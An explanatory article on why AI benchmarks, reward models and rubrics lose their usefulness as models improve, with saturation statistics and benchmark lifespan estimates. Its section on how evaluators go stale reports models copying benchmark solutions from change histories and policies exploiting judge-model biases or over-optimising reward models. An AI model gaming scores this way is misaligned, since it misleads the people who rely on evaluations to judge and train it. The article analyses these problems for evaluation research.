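# How fast AI evaluations go stale as models improve, and how to forecast it

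## What does it mean for an evaluation to go stale?

An AI evaluation is a procedure for scoring what an AI model produces. Companies use evaluations to decide which model to release and how to train the next one, and outside researchers use them to track how capable models are. An evaluation goes stale when its scores no longer give people the information they built it to provide. This usually happens because models improve. A test that was hard for one year's best models is easy for the next year's, and then nobody can use it to tell which of two good models is better.

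### Evaluators and the decisions they serve

An *evaluator* is anything that scores a model's output. The most familiar kind is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates the questions as PhD-level. Benchmark results also affect where money and attention go. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep-learning boom to 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

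Training needs scores too. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. Where no program can check an answer, the scores often come from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human or AI preferences. For example, raters might read pairs of summaries of the same news article and mark the better one in each pair. A reward model trained on thousands of these judgments can score summaries that nobody has rated, and the algorithm uses those scores to train the policy.

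A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, and a *judge model* is a language model that grades answers, often by applying a rubric. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) used both to train a small model to write video scripts. One language model wrote a rubric for each request. A judge model then gave every script a whole-number score on each criterion, and the reward was the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum. Some benchmarks also use rubrics, and those in APEX-Agents, which covers corporate law, consulting and investment banking, are very detailed. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, explains in its *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that an answer about a data breach can lose a point for not saying whether the breach violated one particular contract clause.

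Laboratories also test models for abilities they hope not to find. Before releasing its model Claude Mythos 5.1, the AI company Anthropic ran the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images, as part of assessing whether the model could help someone make a known biological weapon. Human experts averaged 0.221 on the test, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats any model score at or above that figure as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, whereas a score well below the expert average would have helped to rule the danger out.

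### Why a test informs only over a limited range

As Epoch AI points out, a test can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one if both score 0%, or a really good model from an extremely good one if both score 100%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the floor is 25% because guessing earns that much. The score rises with ability only between these two extremes, so a plot of score against ability looks like a stretched S. In that middle range the test has *discriminative power*, meaning it can tell a better model or answer from a worse one.

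The difficulty of the tasks determines where the middle lies, and how much that difficulty varies largely determines how wide it is. If all the questions are about equally hard, scores rise from nearly all wrong to nearly all right over a narrow range of ability. A mixture of easy and hard questions stays useful for longer, but with the same number of questions it measures each level of ability less precisely. Changing the unit of measurement does not remove the limit on an evaluation's range. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Hours have no upper limit, but the measure still depends on a set of tasks that only get so long and so hard, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) already describes it as saturated.

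The same arithmetic applies to rubrics. The training algorithm that Tian and colleagues used samples a group of answers to one request and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose four scripts all earn the full two points for including every character the user asked for. Each total and the average rise by two, so the differences that drive learning don't change. If every criterion behaved like this, the policy would learn nothing from the request. A criterion on which all four scripts earn zero is currently just as uninformative, but Tian and colleagues keep such criteria because a uniformly low score can mark a requirement that the policy has yet to meet. Similarly, a benchmark that is too hard for current models becomes more informative as models improve, while one that is already too easy does not.

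An evaluation's scores must vary across answers, and they must also track the right thing. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) states both conditions for a single criterion, where v is the criterion's scores across a set of answers and z is whether those answers are correct. The criterion counts as valid only if std(v) > 0, meaning that the answers differ on it, and corr(v, z) > α, meaning that the correlation between meeting it and being correct exceeds a chosen threshold. An evaluator can lose either property. A loss of variation is easy to notice, but scores can stop tracking correctness while still looking normal.

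### How evaluators go stale

An evaluation most plainly goes stale when scores reach its *ceiling*, the highest score attainable. A test is *saturated* when the best models all score so close to the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* reports that Claude Fable 5 got 94% on GPQA Diamond and that Anthropic considers the test saturated. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about GPQA. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces an index to measure saturation and distinguishes it from *stagnation*, in which the top models also score alike but well below the ceiling. A stagnant test can become useful again when a new type of model arrives.

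A benchmark's effective ceiling may be below 100% because some of its tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, each requiring a model to fix a reported problem and pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the hidden tests rejected fixes that worked. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

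Differences between models can also become smaller than the measurement noise, even when scores are far from the maximum. Scores are noisy because a test has a limited number of questions and a model's answers vary from run to run. If two models each get about 90% on a 200-question test, their scores must differ by nearly six points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, by the simplest calculation. For example, on Anthropic's updated version of the virology test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55, while on the older version they scored 0.56 and 0.59. The ranking reversed when the test software changed, and Anthropic does not treat differences of that size as meaningful.

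An evaluation can also go stale through leakage, where test items end up in the training data. OpenAI had one model question three others, each from a different company, about the SWE-bench Verified tasks. All three could reproduce the reference fix or exact wording from the problem description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given little more than its identifier. Leakage changes scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling that parameter from the software's release notes. Keeping a test private is the obvious defence against leaks, but scores can still reach the ceiling as models get better at the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturate about as much as public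 ones, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is thin.

Models can learn to satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark of the same kind, from the projects' own change histories, and that the independent tester Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings. Developers can also put high benchmark scores first while their models lag in the abilities behind them, which Epoch AI calls "benchmaxxing". The problem is worse when the score is used in training, because the algorithm reinforces whatever raises it. *DR Tulu* (2025) cites several earlier findings that when a judge model applies one general rubric to every question, the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's biases.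 Training too hard against a reward model causes a similar failure called *overoptimization*, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality falls.

An evaluation can go stale when the model being graded becomes more capable than the grader. Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, relies on people to judge whether a customer would accept the AI's work. This has been easy so far because the failures are obvious. For example, one model asked to draw the Superman logo produced an unrecognisable blob. Burnham expects the judging to get harder as the work gets closer to acceptable. Rubrics that a model writes from memory have the same weakness, because they are limited to what that model knows. If the model being graded learns to search for better evidence, it may get no credit for it.

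Finally, the task may no longer represent what people care about, even though the scoring works as designed. In an exchange published by Epoch AI, Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks there, says that in 2020 he would have expected models able to answer GPQA-style questions to affect the economy much more than they have. Burnham replies that the benchmark only ever measured the ability to answer self-contained science questions, which high-scoring models do have. Burnham seems right about what the test measured, but people read more into it, and they didn't have to find out how little a high score would mean while models were still failing. Hardt (2025) warns in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that test scores mislead most when people compare machines with humans. He also reports that rankings of models hold up better than their scores. When researchers retrained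 the well-known ImageNet models from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately messy substitute for ImageNet, the models came out in the same order, whereas accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets.

### Which of these a capability trend can forecast

A *capability score* is a single number for a model's general ability, estimated from many benchmarks. If these scores rise steadily and a benchmark's difficulty can be measured on the same scale, we can extend the trend to estimate roughly when the best models will pass the benchmark. How useful this estimate is depends on how the evaluation goes stale.

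| What goes wrong | Can a capability trend forecast it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reach the ceiling | Yes | An audit of faulty tasks, to locate the ceiling |
| Differences sink below noise | Largely | The number of tasks, and how closely rival models match |
| The policy outclasses the grader | In part | The grader's own accuracy on work of that quality |
| Models exploit the scoring | Only that the risk grows | Inspection of how high-scoring answers earned their scores |
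| Test items leak | No | Probes for memorised tasks and solutions |
| The task stops standing for what matters | No | Results outside the test, such as use at work |

In practice, an evaluation can go stale for several reasons at once, and a curve of scores does not separate them. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That could have meant that the models were reaching the limit of their ability or that few sound tasks were left to solve, and only OpenAI's audit showed how much of the problem was in the benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, yet OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. If so, at least a tenth of the tasks are both broken and passed, which is possible because some have tests so lax that an incomplete fix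 passes. A forecast that extended this curve would therefore not have tracked programming ability alone.

### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark is valid, a saturated score means that models can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues therefore call saturation neutral, and a problem only where it does not reflect mastery. Burnham argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is worth having, because it puts a number on what had been an impression. But once models saturate a benchmark, nobody can use it to rank the next ones.

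Tests for dangerous abilities go stale sooner. The virology test can still compare models because there is plenty of room above 0.58, but its results stopped being reassuring once models passed the expert average. Another Anthropic test measures how well a model can run an online influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets are simulated people.

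When a safety test saturates, its replacement is often less exact. Recent Claude models have beaten the highest human baselines on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill, and Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model, along with measures of how fast its research is moving. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before, and cites the saturation of its most concrete tests as one reason.

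### Calendar time and training time

Benchmarks go stale over time as each new model attempts the same fixed test, and scores don't change between releases. The host of Epoch AI's podcast discussion says most benchmarks last months and really good ones last a year or two. GPQA came out at the end of 2023 and, in Burnham's judgment, saturated only in the winter of 2025.

Reward models and rubrics go stale within a single training run because the policy trains directly against them. Each update pushes the policy towards answers that the evaluator scores highly, and away from the kind it was built to judge. Tian and colleagues check each group of answers for saturated criteria before using those answers to update the policy. *AMARIS* (2026), another system for revising rubrics during training, has a language model read a report on the latest batch. If rewards are high and the answers generic,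 the model is instructed to make the criteria more demanding, for instance by moving from "no grammar errors" to Socratic reasoning. It makes more sense to measure this kind of staleness in training steps, or in the policy's distance from its starting point (measured as *KL divergence*), than in days, because the amount of training done in a day depends on the speed of the hardware.

A reward model can go stale both as a training run proceeds and as stronger models become available. Its staleness depends on the policy being trained, so if a laboratory abandons a run and starts again from the original model, the old reward model is back in the range it was built for. If the laboratory starts instead from next year's stronger model, the same reward model may be outside that range from the first step.

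## How is saturation measured, and how common is it?

Benchmarks are easier to check for staleness than reward models or rubrics, because many models are tested on the same benchmark and their scores are public. In an ICML 2026 study, Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were highly saturated. That count depends heavily on how they estimate measurement noise, and it includes benchmarks on which the best models are tied well below a perfect score.

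### Choosing the 60 benchmarks

The team found 190 benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. It kept those that appeared in at least five of these documents and were text-only, with public documentation, clear scoring rules and a usable leaderboard (a public ranking of models by score). The team added two more benchmarks after searching highly cited papers, then looked for others of kinds that were scarce, such as multilingual ones. For each benchmark, annotators recorded the five best scores and properties such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions, and a second person reviewed the entries.

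These rules favour benchmarks that developers kept reporting. A test that saturated quickly and fell out of use, or a hard test released in late 2025, might not have reached five reports. The results therefore describe the benchmarks that developers relied on in those years and may not hold for benchmarks in general.

### The saturation index

The study compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. Whether the gap between them means anything depends on the noise. A score s on n right-or-wrong questions has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), which is roughly how much it would vary if someone drew a different set of n similar questions. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller "effective" size, n to the power 0.5, because they don't want the result to depend too strongly on the size of the test. The calculation has three steps:

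SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^0.5 )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The index S equals 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. The study calls saturation very low when S is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or above.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The effective size is 20, so the standard error of the gap is 8.8 percentage points, R is 0.34 and S is 0.89, which indicates high saturation. With the same scores but all 400 questions used in the calculation, the standard error is 2.0 points, R is 1.52 and S is 0.10, which indicates low saturation.

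Switching from the effective size to the full size multiplies R² by √n, which raises S to the power √n. For 400 questions that is the 20th power, so a benchmark needs an S above 0.98 under the study's default to stay at 0.7 or more with the full size. This makes the S values much smaller but tends to keep them in order. Akhtar and colleagues work through five benchmarks in detail, and the last column below shows S recalculated with the full n.

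| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | S, effective size | S, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

All five benchmarks change bin, but their order stays the same. The index is therefore much better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. Using the full size would certainly lower the count of 29.

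Using the smaller size is partly justified, because the standard error covers only the luck of which questions are on the test, while leaderboard scores also differ because testers use different prompts and settings. But the square root is a very crude correction, since it treats the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam as 50. The study's own significance test counts models as tied when R is below 1.96, and R for that benchmark is 1.23. The benchmark's top models are therefore tied by that test, yet the study says the benchmark has strong discriminative power. With the full size, R would be 8.7, which fits that description much better.

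Even the full-size formula overstates the noise, because it treats two models as if they had answered different questions. They answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, therefore compares models question by question, in a paired comparison. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference is about half of what the unpaired formula gives. In the 400-question example, this would cut the standard error to about 1.4 points and make the three-point gap statistically significant.

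Running each model several times and averaging helps too. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% on it must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to be significant. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. The saturation index can't use this method because it takes only total scores from leaderboards. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers comparing several models report the pairwise differences and their standard errors, which would largely fix the problem.

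### What the study found

Of the 29 benchmarks with an S of at least 0.7, 14 were at 0.9 or above. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend is not statistically significant. S was at least 0.7 for 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% of those over 60 months old, and the average rose from 0.51 to 0.60. Age does show a consistent effect in a joint regression, which estimates how each property relates to S while holding the others fixed. The regression fits the data closely, with an R² of 0.88, but it has many predictors for only 60 benchmarks, so I don't expect it to predict new cases nearly as well.

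The number of questions was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests were less saturated. This is partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. If the benchmark in the example had 1,600 questions and the same scores, S would fall from 0.89 to 0.79. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, so the advice to build them is sound. But the finding doesn't show that models take longer to master a large test than a small one.

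Several popular safeguards made no reliable difference:

- **Private test sets.** These saturated about as much as public ones, but the study had too few of them to rule out a large benefit.
- **Open-ended answers.** The 31 benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice. The two groups are similar in size and age, so this is the most convincing of the negative results.
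- **Varied wording.** The 14 benchmarks that generate questions from templates did not differ significantly from the other 46.
- **More languages.** English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, and the team attributes the difference to age.

Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but the association was no longer significant once the team controlled for benchmark age.

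The study reports that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones at comparable ages, and that some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. Experts may write questions that are harder to answer by shortcuts. But the groups differ significantly in age, and crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from having experts write the questions. The same problem affects the finding that benchmarks with documented flaws are more saturated. Those benchmarks are 20 months older on average, so people have also had more time to find their flaws.

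The study's hypotheses are about which benchmarks saturate faster, but it can't test them directly because it has only one set of top scores per benchmark. Two three-year-old benchmarks could both have an S of 0.9 even if one saturated after six months and the other last week. Measuring speed requires scores from many dates, which Akhtar and colleagues call for in future work.

### Ties below the ceiling

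The index detects ties among the top models but doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the index doesn't measure how far the top models are from the actual ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 with top models at about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues say looks more like stagnation. The 29 benchmarks are therefore a mixture of saturated and stagnant ones.

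The index can put a test that still has room to register better models in the same bin as tests that have none. The five best scores the study lists for GPQA Diamond range from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of about 0.8, or high saturation. Claude Fable 5 later scored 94%.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to a wider set of benchmarks, including seven for writing. All but one of the writing benchmarks were highly saturated, and most had top scores well below the maximum. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Majumdar argues that each task has its own ceiling, set by how much of the right answer the input determines. A maths problem determines its answer completely, but a request for a story leaves out what a particular reader will enjoy, and no model can recover that missing information.

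This may well be right, but the scores don't establish it, because they would look the same if models had only temporarily stopped improving at writing. The index may also exaggerate ties on tests with graded marks. Its variance formula, s(1 − s), is correct when each answer is marked right or wrong, but for marks between 0 and 1 it gives the largest possible variance, so it tends to overstate the noise.

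Estimating the ceiling from the trend in scores is risky too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the best scores over time and estimated a ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond, which Claude Fable 5 has since passed. Its estimate for HumanEval was 104%, which is impossible. Auditing the questions, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, is slower but gives a better estimate.

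### Other definitions of saturation

Researchers use the word "saturated" for several different conditions, and a benchmark can meet one without meeting the others.

| Criterion | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Models reach the human baseline | Can models do these tasks as well as the people who took the test? |
| The best score passes 90% | Is there much room left at the top? |
| Over half of models pass 80% | Can the test still help someone choose among all the models on offer? |
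| The spread of scores shrinks | Do current models still get different scores? |
| The best score stops rising | Has measured progress on this test stopped? |
| The top five are within the noise (Akhtar and colleagues) | Can the test tell the best models apart? |

Akhtar and colleagues reject the human baseline as a measure of saturation because many benchmarks lack a good one, and because a test can still rank models that have passed it, as the Virology Capabilities Test does. Whether models have reached human level has little to do with whether a test can still distinguish between them, though it matters a great deal for deciding whether a model is dangerous or could do a job.

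Krakauer treats a benchmark as saturated once frontier models pass 90%. A fixed threshold like this is easy to apply, but faulty tasks can keep the highest achievable score below 90%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, concludes that a raw score threshold is not a universal criterion.

The 80% rule comes from *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested 41 models on identifying the purpose of a user's request. On SNIPS, a set of smart-home commands with only seven possible labels, 32 of the 41 passed 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% despite doing very badly on the other tests. A company that relied on SNIPS could make a serious mistake, so the rule suits choosing a model for this task. It would work poorly for judging tests of frontier models, because adding a dozen weak models to the comparison could make a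 saturated test look unsaturated.

Measures of spread also depend on which models we choose. Krakauer proposes the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, reports that the five best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of one another on that benchmark but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. The contrast is partly an artefact of selection, because the five highest scorers on one test will be close together on that test but need not be close on another. The tie on SWE-bench Verified is probably still real. With 500 tasks and scores around 80%, a gap of 1.3 points gives an index of about 0.77 even at full size, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated whichever size we use.

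In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) instead studied how the best scores on computer-vision and language benchmarks changed over time. They used an algorithm to sort 1,079 curves into three groups by shape. The best score grew steadily in 460, rose early and then flattened in 378, and stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump in 241. The flattened group is 35% of the total, but this isn't comparable with the 48% that Akhtar and colleagues found, because a curve can flatten when models reach the ceiling, when the technology stalls or when researchers move on to another test. The 241 late jumps are a good reason not to assume that a flattened curve has reached the ceiling.

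*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) avoids some of this confusion by scoring discrimination and headroom separately. It uses results on 158 benchmarks, collected from the technical reports of 117 models. Discrimination combines the overall spread of scores with the share of model pairs whose scores clearly differ. Headroom is mostly the distance from a perfect score, averaged so that stronger models count for more. Tau2-bench-Telecom gets 0.90 for discrimination but only 0.11 for headroom, so it separates models well overall, but strong models have little room left to improve. Humanity's Last Exam has lower discrimination (0.66) but much more headroom (0.63), a difference that a single index would hide.

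Zhu and colleagues' measure of discrimination does not account for how many questions a benchmark has. It counts two models as different if the gap between their scores exceeds 2% of the range of scores on that benchmark. On HumanEval, where only four models reported scores, every pair counts as different. But 2% of the range there is less than half a point, and each of the 164 problems is worth 0.6 points, so two models could count as different because one solved one more problem. Zhu and colleagues also measure headroom up to a perfect score, which includes points that models can't earn because some questions are faulty.

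I think Akhtar and colleagues are right to judge whether a benchmark can still rank the best models by comparing the gap between those models' scores with the noise. Their estimate of the noise is the weak part of the method.

### When to retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues advise the people who run benchmarks to set criteria for revising or retiring them, and to apply these criteria once the index is consistently above a high threshold, though they don't give a number for it. In the meantime, they want leaderboards to publish uncertainty and how close the top scores are, along with the best result. They also recommend larger test sets, separate scores for sub-skills, and regular updates with new or deliberately difficult questions.

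Their own cases only weakly support the last of these. LiveBench is updated regularly but still has an index of 0.99, and LiveCodeBench, which is also built to change over time, has 0.77. Updates can stop models from memorising the answers, but if the new questions are about as hard as the old ones, models will still saturate the benchmark as they improve.

In their conference slides, they warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, because regulators often can't revise the lists as fast as the tests go stale. They worry most about saturated benchmarks with known flaws, where a high score suggests that a question about a model's abilities is settled when it isn't. They suggest an index that would track saturation as new scores arrive, but its accuracy would depend on leaderboards. Many of these are out of date, and different leaderboards for the same benchmark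 can use different settings.

I think a high index alone is too weak a reason to retire a benchmark, because that rule would also remove stagnant benchmarks that may recover, such as the slides' example of the first version of ARC-AGI. It would be safer to retire a benchmark only if the top models stay tied over several releases and an audit shows that few sound questions remain unsolved. Benchmark organisers often have each model's answer to every question, so they can first run the paired comparison to find out whether the tie is real.

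## How long have benchmarks lasted, and what ended them?

Models have scored 90% or more on six of the ten well-known benchmarks compared below. Four of the six reached that point 17 to 24 months after release, and the other two took more than three years. A benchmark can also end before scores get that high. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified when the best score was 80.9%.

### Ten benchmarks, two thresholds

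The table shows the number of months from each benchmark's release to the first score of at least 50% and to the first of at least 90%. A fixed threshold is a crude test of saturation, but it works the same way for every benchmark.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems. FrontierMath contains research-level maths problems in tiers of rising difficulty. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions.

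I count in calendar months and use only scores published by a benchmark's organisers, a model's developer or Epoch AI. A less prominent system may have crossed a threshold earlier, so each finished count is an upper limit. Launch scores come from the organisers, except for GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, where I use Epoch AI's own runs, and SWE-bench Pro, where I use OpenAI's score.

The latest scores for GPQA Diamond, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which dates from early September 2026, when The Next Web (2026) reported on the model's release. Scores for the games come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. R&D World (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for both SWE-bench versions, and Vellum gives those for Humanity's Last Exam. A dash means that OpenAI's September results omit the benchmark.

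| Benchmark | Released | Best at release | Months to 50% | Months to 90% | Latest best | Scores that crossed the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | 0% | 61 | 73 | 98.5% | o3 preview 76%, GPT-5.2 Pro 90.5% (both from the organisers) |
| MMLU | Sep 2020 | 49% | 15 | 39 | – | Gopher 60% (DeepMind), Gemini Ultra 90% (Google) |
| GSM8K | Oct 2021 | 55% | 0 | 17 | – | Launch system 55% (its paper), GPT-4 92% (Epoch AI) |
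| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 42% | 7 | 24 | 96.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54% (Epoch AI), Gemini 3 Pro 92% (Google) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33% | 4 | 20 | 95.5% | o3 preview 72% (its developer), Claude Mythos Preview 93.9% (R&D World) |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Nov 2024 | 2% | over 10 | over 10 | 27% (Aug 2025) | None; the latest best is GPT-5's (Epoch AI) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Jan 2025 | 9% | 15 | over 20 | 60.9% | Claude Mythos Preview 56.8% (R&D World) |
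| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | under 5% | 9 | 18 | 95.0% | GPT-5.2 Pro 54% (the organisers), GPT-5.6 Sol 92.5% (OpenAI) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Sep 2025 | 23% | 3 | over 8 | 80.3% | GPT-5.2 56% (its developer) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Mar 2026 | under 1% | 6 | over 6 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra 62.7% (ARC Prize) |

Different test settings can move these dates by months. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. In Epoch AI's runs, no model reached 65% until o1 in December.

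The effect on ARC-AGI-3 is much larger. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with OpenAI's own tools for long conversations, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. So ARC-AGI-3 either lasted six months or is still in use, depending on which setup you think is fair.

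### Why the average finished lifespan misleads

The six finished lifespans average 32 months. This average is biased downwards because it leaves out the four benchmarks with no recorded score of 90%. For example, a benchmark released in March 2025 could be included in the average by September 2026 only if it lasted 18 months or less.

Statisticians call an unfinished lifespan *censored*: we know that it exceeds some number of months, but not by how much. The standard way to use such observations is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates S(t), the share of benchmarks that last longer than t months:

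S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all times tᵢ ≤ t at which a benchmark reached 90%

Here dᵢ is the number of benchmarks that reached 90% at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still under observation and below 90% just before tᵢ. A censored benchmark counts toward nᵢ only until our last observation of it.

Three of the ten benchmarks drop out at 6, 8 and 10 months, before any has finished, so seven remain at month 17. Humanity's Last Exam drops out at month 20, just after SWE-bench Verified finishes.

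| Month | Benchmark reaching 90% | Still at risk | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | GSM8K | 7 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| 18 | ARC-AGI-2 | 6 | 0.86 × 5/6 = 0.71 |
| 20 | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 0.71 × 4/5 = 0.57 |
| 24 | GPQA Diamond | 3 | 0.57 × 2/3 = 0.38 |
| 39 | MMLU | 2 | 0.38 × 1/2 = 0.19 |
| 73 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 0 |

The estimated median lifespan is 24 months, the first time at which S(t) falls to one half or less. The mean, the area under the curve, is 34 months, compared with 32 for the finished benchmarks alone. Including unfinished benchmarks changes the mean only slightly because ARC-AGI-1 dominates both means. Without ARC-AGI-1, the finished benchmarks average 24 months.

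Ten benchmarks are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% interval for the share lasting beyond 20 months runs from about 0.20 to 0.94. I also picked the benchmarks by hand, and all of them are famous, so the interval understates the real uncertainty.

The method also assumes that benchmarks drop out of observation for reasons unrelated to how long they have left, which is doubtful for at least two of these benchmarks. The FrontierMath scores stop in September 2025, but OpenAI has since reported 97.6% on a revised version of the harder Tier 4. Scores on Tiers 1–3 have almost certainly passed 90% too, between months 10 and 22, which would lower the median to between 20 and 22 months. Developers may abandon SWE-bench Pro for its faults before any model scores 90% on it. Counting ARC-AGI-3 as finished at six months leaves the median at 24 months.

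### The older record

Ott and colleagues' 2022 study covers far more benchmarks, mostly from before today's large language models. Many of these benchmarks were barely used. Only 1,935 of the 3,765 in computer vision and language (51%) had results from three or more dates, so the other half have hardly any trend to measure.

Ott and colleagues also classified a benchmark as "disbanded" from the year its results stopped. The number of disbanded benchmarks peaked in 2021, but they warn that this is probably partly because their data end in mid-2022. This is the censoring problem again, since a benchmark with no results for a year may be dead, or its next result may not have come out yet.

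Epoch AI states that recent benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Four of the six finished lifespans in my table fall in that range, and MMLU's is three months over. I think the range is a reasonable rule of thumb for benchmarks that people actually use, though it doesn't help much in predicting how long any particular one will last.

### Are lifespans getting shorter?

Recent benchmarks seem to have started out harder for models than earlier ones. The best systems scored between 42% and 55% on MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at release, but under 10% on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Recent benchmarks could have short lives because models are improving faster, but these scores count against the other explanation, that models can already half solve new benchmarks at release.

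A benchmark with low scores at launch doesn't last long if progress comes in jumps. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*). GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% in the standard setup. With OpenAI's tools, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need more moves than people even when it solved a game.

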